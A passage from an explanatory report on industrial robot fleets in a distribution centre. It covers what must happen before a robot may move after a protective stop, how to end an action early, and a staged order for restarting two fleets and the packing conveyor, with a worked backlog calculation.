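| A person is in its path | A clear path, if automatic restart is allowed | Wait briefly |
| Somebody pressed the emergency stop | A manual reset and a separate start | Close the area and reroute |
| The next aisle is full | Permission from Fleet A's manager | Wait, and send no more robots there |
| The maintenance model has withdrawn it | A technician's approval | Plan around it until it leaves |

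The order-release optimiser needs the same information in a form that lets it treat a protective stop as lost capacity, not as idle robots that need more work. The stock program should exclude the missing shipments from its demand estimate. The inventory that CISA and its partners recommend would show which systems need each message.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, adds the case of a robot that loses its permission to act although nothing is broken or dangerous. Stopping halfway through a movement can itself create a hazard. For instance, a robot that has half lifted a shelf may need to put it down before stopping. Engineers therefore have to define an approved way to end each action early.

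Gill-Lakhowal points out that some of these definitions may already exist in standards such as PackML and ISA-88. PackML, a set of common states for packaging machines, distinguishes a machine waiting because of its own condition from one waiting because of the machines around it. Engineers still need to check that the definitions cover every action. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments in tests and comparing the robot's actions with the approved plan. In a plant with several suppliers, the test should also record what the neighbouring systems do.

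### Restarting without a second failure

A plant may still not be ready to run after the original fault is removed. If robots are in a traffic jam when an emergency stop occurs, the jam resumes when they restart. A jam may clear only with a much smaller fleet, as in the population model of Kuckling and colleagues, so a restart may need fewer robots than normal operation.

ISO requires reset and start to be separate for safety, and this separation also gives operators time to prepare. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, makes users responsible for planning restart behaviour based on their own risk analysis. That analysis should cover both the machine being restarted and the systems connected to it.

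After a 20-minute stop of both fleets, the distribution centre could restart in this order:

1. A technician confirms that the cause has gone and that nobody is in the aisles, then resets the stop. Nothing moves yet.
2. Both fleet managers compare the robots' actual positions with their records. They replace any routes and reservations from before the stop, because the floor has changed.
3. The packing conveyor starts first, then Fleet B, then Fleet A. Each stage then has somewhere to deliver its loads.
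4. The fleet managers release robots in groups of ten, beginning with those nearest the ends of the crowded aisles. They wait for each group to clear before releasing the next.
5. The optimiser limits new orders to what the hall can handle, and adds the backlog gradually.

If the centre normally ships 600 boxes an hour, the stop leaves a backlog of 200. With 10 per cent spare capacity, clearing it takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the centre returns to full speed after 2:40 pm, some boxes will miss the 6 pm deadline. A supervisor should choose which orders to postpone before the robots start moving, because releasing every order at once could jam the aisles again.
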